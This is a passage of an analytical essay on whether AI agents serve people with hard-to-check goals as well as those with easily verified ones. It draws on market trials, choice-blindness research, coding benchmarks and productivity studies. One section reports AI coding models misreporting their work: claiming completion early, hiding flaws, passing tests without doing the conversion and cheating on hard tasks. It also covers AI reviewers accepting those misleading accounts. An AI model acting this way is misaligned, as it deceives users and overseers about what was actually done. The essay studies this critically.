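In an earlier trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent matched its owner's taste so closely that it bought him the exact snowboard he already had, because it had no information about what he owned.

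The researchers ran four versions of the market at once and exchanged goods based on only one. In two of the versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. The average price was about $20, so these differences were roughly 12% or 13% of the price. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals.

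The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. Ben could similarly lose influence to Ada deal by deal and still feel quite satisfied with his system.

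However, the loss came from having a worse model, and the hopeful view assumes that Ada and Ben have the same one. With the model held fixed, people's instructions about bargaining made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set, and buyers who asked for such tactics did not pay less. In Project Swap, too, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. On this evidence, two people with the same model should do about equally well at trading, even if they describe their wishes very differently.

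Other research makes that less certain. Imas and colleagues (2025) had people write prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the outcomes varied more than when people bargained directly with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) likewise reports that results still differed substantially between principals. People who write better instructions may therefore do better with the same AI. This skill is different from having simple values, but Ada's instructions are easier to write well.

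None of these trials compared people with simple wishes to people with complicated ones. A direct test could give every participant $200 and two agents, with all agents running the same model. Each participant would instruct one agent to get as many batteries as possible and the other to make a spare room pleasant to sit in. Each agent would trade for a week to increase its budget before spending it. Because every participant would instruct both agents, differences in skill at writing instructions would largely cancel out.

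The researchers could measure share by comparing the two budgets just before the agents spent them. They could measure yield for the batteries by comparing the number bought with the most that the money could have bought. For the room, they could ask each participant to rate it against rooms designed for the same money by the participant and by a professional decorator, without saying who designed which, and ask again six months later. Repeating all of this with stronger models and with more questions would show whether the room's yield caught up with that of the batteries. The hopeful view predicts equal budgets from the start. It doesn't require the room's yield to catch up, but Ben would be much better off if it did.

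### Preferences that form during the questioning

Some participants in such a test might not have settled what they find pleasant, and asking them could change the answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reviews a good deal of psychological evidence that people often form a preference while answering, instead of recalling one they already have. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choice by nonexistent differences between the stockings.

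Johansson and colleagues went further by secretly swapping people's choices. After participants picked the more attractive of two faces in photographs, the experimenters handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps. In the rest, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Researchers call this choice blindness. It also occurs with moral and political opinions, although participants noticed between a third and a half of those swaps.

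Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison that developers use to train AI systems. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI-written answers and chose the better one. Four times per person, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that correctly linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

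These choices mattered little to the people who made them, and the page did not show the two answers side by side. Some people may have noticed the swap without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of it at some point. Ben cares far more about schools than these people cared about the morning star. But people missed at least half of the swaps even on moral and political questions, where they had their own opinions to defend.

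A swap can also have lasting effects. Wu cites studies in which people later preferred the faces they had been tricked into defending, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If Ben's system misrecorded his view on closing small village schools and asked him to explain it, he might argue for the recorded view and then come to hold it. The system could cause this even while sincerely trying to help him.

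Replacing Ben's answers with a model's predictions of them does not avoid the problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), models judged what a described person would prefer, and their judgments depended on which model the researchers used and how they asked. For instance, a model might estimate that a lamp is worth $30 to someone, then predict that the same person would rather have $20 than the lamp. The paper notes that people are also inconsistent and proposes giving them the same test to see whether models are worse.

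Models can also be talked out of their own judgments. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, but one of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it in 52% of cases when its first reply had given the choice without reasons. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, a typical model did so about 91% of the time.

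### Which errors shrink

More questions reduce some errors but not others. Take again the question of how much freedom Ben would give up for a closer community. Each answer contains a random error with variance *e*, and the wording of the question also pushes all his answers in one direction by an amount *b*. After *n* questions, the average of his answers has an expected squared error of

b² + e/n

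If *b* is 2 and *e* is 16, the error is 20 after one question, 5 after 16 questions and 4.01 after 1,600. Repeating the same question cannot bring it below 4. The system could vary the wording so that the pushes from different wordings partly cancel, which would help if Ben had a settled view and the wording was distorting his answers. If he has no settled view, there is no true value for the answers to approach, and the system can only report that his answers change with the wording.

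The experiments with missing information mostly concern the errors that do shrink. Newer models generally guessed more and made better use of answers, a few questions recovered much of the loss, and training improved the questions. These results support the claim that AI can serve Ada and Ben about equally well, to the extent that Ben knows what he wants and can say it. The tests used older models than the best available in late 2026, so the remaining gap may already be smaller.

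Errors from unsettled preferences need a different remedy. A faithful system could show Ben where his answers conflict, give him the arguments on each side, let him live in two kinds of town, and then ask him again a year later. Nobody has tested a process like that on anything close to a view of a good society. The coding tasks had correct answers, the interviews lasted minutes, and the participants in Anthropic's markets wanted things like books and bicycles. Someone who gets the wrong book soon finds out and can give it away, but Ben may not find out that he chose the wrong kind of school until the children who went there are adults.

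## What AI in daily use does well and badly

Software is the best place outside the laboratory to look for unequal service, because programmers usually find out much sooner than Ben will whether an AI system has given them what they wanted. A program can check whether new code passes its tests, much as a scale can weigh Ada's crystals. But only people who know the project can judge whether the code is worth keeping, and it may take months to learn whether anyone needed it.

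### Very large tasks with cheap checks

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, described AI systems doing software engineering (SWE) work that would take people months or years. The tasks needed few new ideas, and checking them was easy and took few resources.

Greenblatt compared tasks by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half of the time. Task length is the time a person would need. He guessed that on tasks that are easy to check, the best public models had a time horizon of between a month and several years. That was about 20 times their horizon on a standard set of tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. He had expected a factor of about 4, and thought one well above 100 was plausible. On typical work inside AI companies, he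 put the horizon at a third to a half of the METR figure. His guesses imply that a model able to handle a one-day job at an AI company could handle a job of 40 to 60 days if the work were easy to check.

A cheap check helps developers train the system, and it also helps the system while it works. The system can write a set of tests, run its program against them, repair whatever fails and continue for days. Suppose a project has 100 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time. Without a check, it almost never finishes correctly:

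0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

If a test catches every mistake and the system gets up to three attempts at each step, it nearly always does:

(1 − 0.05³)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.988

Greenblatt's impression was that this ability of a system to check its own work accounts for most of the difference. Some tasks are easy for developers to grade in training but hard for the system to check on the job, and he thought performance on these was much closer to performance on hard-to-check tasks. If he is right, better grading in training would give Ben only a small part of Ada's advantage, because Ben's system would still have no way to notice halfway through a school reform that it had made a mistake.

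Greenblatt also tried this himself on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program came close to a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. But easy checking is not enough when a task needs new ideas. On an AI research problem that was also easy to check, the AI made only about a week's progress, because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

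Another reason for the success on huge projects, according to a commenter, is that they are easy to divide among many workers who each know little about the whole. School reform is harder to divide because a change to the exams affects what teachers need to learn and which pupils stay.

Greenblatt forecast that by the end of 2026 the time horizon on easily checked software tasks would reach years or even decades. He expected the horizon for 90% success to be far shorter, more like hours or days. So even Ada should not assume that a system that sometimes completes a year's work will reliably complete a day's work.

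### Work that looks finished

In a companion report the same month, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt wrote that when he gave AI systems work that was harder to check, they often stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, or made poor work look good. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary programming, and where no program could easily check the result.

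In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

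Another model wrote a set of test questions that required many steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away part of the answer. It showed its user a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues. Ben could ask his system the same question about a school reform, but he would have to know to ask, and he couldn't easily check the reply.

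Cheating was also common on some very hard tasks without a clean automatic score. Greenblatt saw it in well over half of the attempts at certain kinds of task, though he did not know how widely that rate applied. A second AI system, used as a reviewer, could catch much of it, especially if he told it what to look for, but such reviewers sometimes accepted the first system's misleading account. He estimated that reviewers and instructions designed for the particular problem had solved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another.

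Greenblatt suspected that training was the cause. If graders reward work that looks complete, a system may learn to skip the parts where it might visibly fail. Such a system would be close to Christiano's imagined model BAD, which gives whatever answer its trainers will rate highly. But Greenblatt thought current systems had probably picked up a collection of bad habits rather than one coherent goal of this kind, and he had not seen Anthropic's models tell clear and obviously deliberate lies.

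These reports rest mainly on one expert's experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, along with what other users told him. He did not give the same model matched sets of easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. His hard-to-check tasks were often also harder to do, so difficulty may explain part of the contrast. He also worked in an unusual way, leaving systems to run for a long time on problems near the limit of their ability.

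The models have also changed since then. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be much rarer within a year, or at least no longer a leading obstacle, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He thought it very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing one, which describes most of what Ben wants from his system.

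### When the tests pass and the maintainer objects

METR (2025) tested AI agents on 18 real tasks from two large software projects and compared automatic scores with expert judgment of the same work. It found that the agents often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because it lacked proper tests, broke formatting rules or was badly written.

A larger study followed in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with automatic tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, to review 296 AI-written pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that maintainers can merge or send back. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

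The maintainers also reviewed 47 human pull requests that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from maintainers were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic tests. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

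Some of the rejected code was merely untidy. Other changes passed the tests but broke something else in the program or failed to fix the fault. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that programmers often write them to confirm one particular solution, so a different valid solution may fail. In a small check by METR, this happened for only 1 of 27 faults.

The 24 points do not measure a fixed limit on what AI can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after review. METR thought that better instructions might solve many of the problems. Maintainers' scores appeared to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence was weak and depended on which of the five models METR included. The newest of the five was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

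Later benchmarks show that newer models still have trouble with this kind of work. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), an article from a software vendor, describes a benchmark that scores code by maintainers' standards. Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on its hardest tasks, at 13.4%. In November, SWE-CoWork tested 11 models as employees of a simulated company with 26 simulated colleagues, who each knew part of what a task required and sometimes disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for whether a change worked but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*).

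As with HiL-Bench, much of that difference could come from counting only complete successes. A model with a 63% chance of passing each of six independent tests would pass all six only about 6% of the time. The models also had to find out what their colleagues wanted, so a model might have failed because it didn't ask them. That is a problem for Ben too, but it is different from having nobody who can judge the finished work.

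### More code and a little more software

A company can also count how much its programmers produce and then look at what became of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software firm whose technology chief told the staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The chosen measure was merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. These are the changes from before the order to the end of the study:

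| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

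AI may not have caused the whole doubling in output. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so this comparison can't show whether AI caused it, and the true effect could lie anywhere between 1.5 times and the full doubling. The gain was 44% in newer parts of the code and a statistically uncertain 12% in parts from before 2022.

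The flat reversal rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not rule out slower damage. People may leave poor code in place because it is troublesome to remove, and code that is hard to maintain causes no obvious problems on the day they merge it. Reviewers had about twice as many pull requests each and said less about them. The count of merged pull requests, which the firm had promised to double, did not reflect this change in reviewing.

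Other evidence suggests that agents' work needs more repair than people's. Scott Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the later fixes, so much of the repair took little human labor.

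Final results have grown much less than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the 180% figure, coding activity per release more than doubled (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a similar pattern at 718 firms. After adopting coding agents, firms wrote about 30% more lines of code but did not resolve significantly more of the issues on their task lists, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes to each pull request, although the pull requests were no larger. Some firms had also tightened their rules for approving code after outages, which could explain part of this.

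A better model may not remove the bottleneck. A US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and most of the developers who had used it in Anthropic's coding tool went back to Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard found that these developers' merge rates barely changed. Pipeline Mag's articles are AI-generated, but He and colleagues also saw no clear extra gain for AI users after three new models came out.

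Controlled experiments on the same question have become difficult. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20% in early 2025. When it tried again with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that their absence probably makes the new estimate of AI's benefit too low.

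Bottlenecks of this sort would remain even with perfectly faithful AI. Somebody has to decide what to build, and customers have only so much time to try new programs. Catalini's economic model predicts a shortage of people who can check AI's work, and Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that firms have mostly adopted AI where checking is quick. If Ada and Ben each run a software company to raise money, both need sales, so extra code that nobody uses helps neither. The slow growth in final results limits how fast both gain influence, but it doesn't favor Ada. She gains an advantage only if her later work on crystals needs less human review than Ben's work on schools.

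### Mathematics, where a program can check the answer

Mathematicians can now write an entire proof in a formal language such as Lean and have software check that every step follows. The check takes little work compared with finding a proof, and a confident summary doesn't affect its result.

AI has done very well under these conditions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they resolved at most four in any year. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

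Counterexamples can be found by lucky searches and are often easy to confirm. They made up only about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

AI can still fail at a task when its answers can be checked reliably. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given its model about 4,000. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. That is impressive for problems this difficult, but the model failed on most of them even though a proof would have been easy to recognize.

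Somebody also has to state the problem correctly. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. About 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after their release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Thomas Bloom had earlier dealt with the same difficulty by hand when he put the mathematician Paul Erdős's hundreds of problems online. Some were ambiguous, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each before listing it (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

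Mathematicians can settle what a problem means in an afternoon or perhaps a month, and then use the resulting check permanently. Ben can't settle his goal in advance, because he will still be revising his idea of a good school while the first pupils are attending it. There is also no agreed way to tell when somebody has resolved how much freedom to give up for a close community, so nobody could make a count like djbinder's for Ben's questions.

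### Whether the task or the model is to blame

The contrast between mathematics and open-ended work may be partly temporary. Some tasks might seem impossible to check because current models do them so badly that there is nothing worth checking. In August 2026, an AI safety researcher tested this idea by giving 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at one task.

The models had to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. In it, two programs argue about which digit a picture shows, and one of them argues for a wrong answer. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

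The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 missed at least one of the 14. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts met them all. Counting only complete successes would therefore show years without progress and then a sudden jump. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close, with subtle errors such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate. A model that meets each requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 14 in 4% of attempts. At 95%, it would do so in 49%.

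The researcher also argued that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with a verifiable reward, because early attempts were so poor that a checker could hardly have ranked them. Once models could produce partly working versions, a checker could rank them well using the same 14 requirements.

Similarly, in METR's study, maintainers accepted barely more code from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Counting only accepted changes would have hidden most of that progress.

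This is a serious challenge to anyone who concludes from today's weak advice on schools that AI will always serve Ben badly. His system may be improving in ways he can't see because its advice is not yet good enough to use. Better advice might also be easier to assess, since experts could compare two detailed and plausible reform plans more usefully than two vague ones.

However, the experiment covers only one task, and the researcher could write the 14 requirements because a published answer already showed what a correct version looked like. A better model would not shorten Ben's wait for a school's results, and a list of requirements would leave out anything he had not yet decided he wanted.

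### What a gap in imperfect systems can show

The hopeful view assumes intent-aligned AI. Greenblatt's experience suggests that the systems in use in early 2026 did not fully meet that condition, so their failures can't directly refute it. A system might do worse on Ben's work because it is not really trying, because it lacks the skill, or because neither it nor anybody else can spot its mistakes. These explanations make different predictions about what happens as alignment improves:

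| Main cause of the gap | As alignment improves | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect intent | The system stops overselling, finishes its work and serves Ben much better | Little else is necessary |
| Weak skill | It admits that its advice on schools is poor, but the advice stays poor | Practice, or a more capable model |
| Lack of checks | It says that it is unsure, but its mistakes remain hard to find | Better checks, or time to see results |

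Evidence from daily use points to all three. Opus 4.5 could often say at once what it had left undone, and Greenblatt got more complete work from it by insisting on thoroughness, which suggests the model had more skill than it was using. On his AI research problem, results were easy to check and the model still had few good ideas, so there it seems to have lacked the skill. The rejected code in METR's study is harder to classify. The agents may not have known the projects' standards, and the tests gave them no sign that anything was wrong.

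A lack of checks can also cause the other two problems, because developers train both skill and intent by grading the AI's work. Alignment itself may therefore improve first on work that people can check.

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by measuring a system's honesty about its work and the quality of that work separately. They could take hard-to-check jobs whose flaws they already know, and record whether each new model does the job better and whether it reports what went wrong without being asked. If honesty and quality rise together while the model's general skill stays the same, poor intent was limiting Ben's system. If the model starts admitting its failures but keeps failing, he needs a more skillful system or a better way to check its work.
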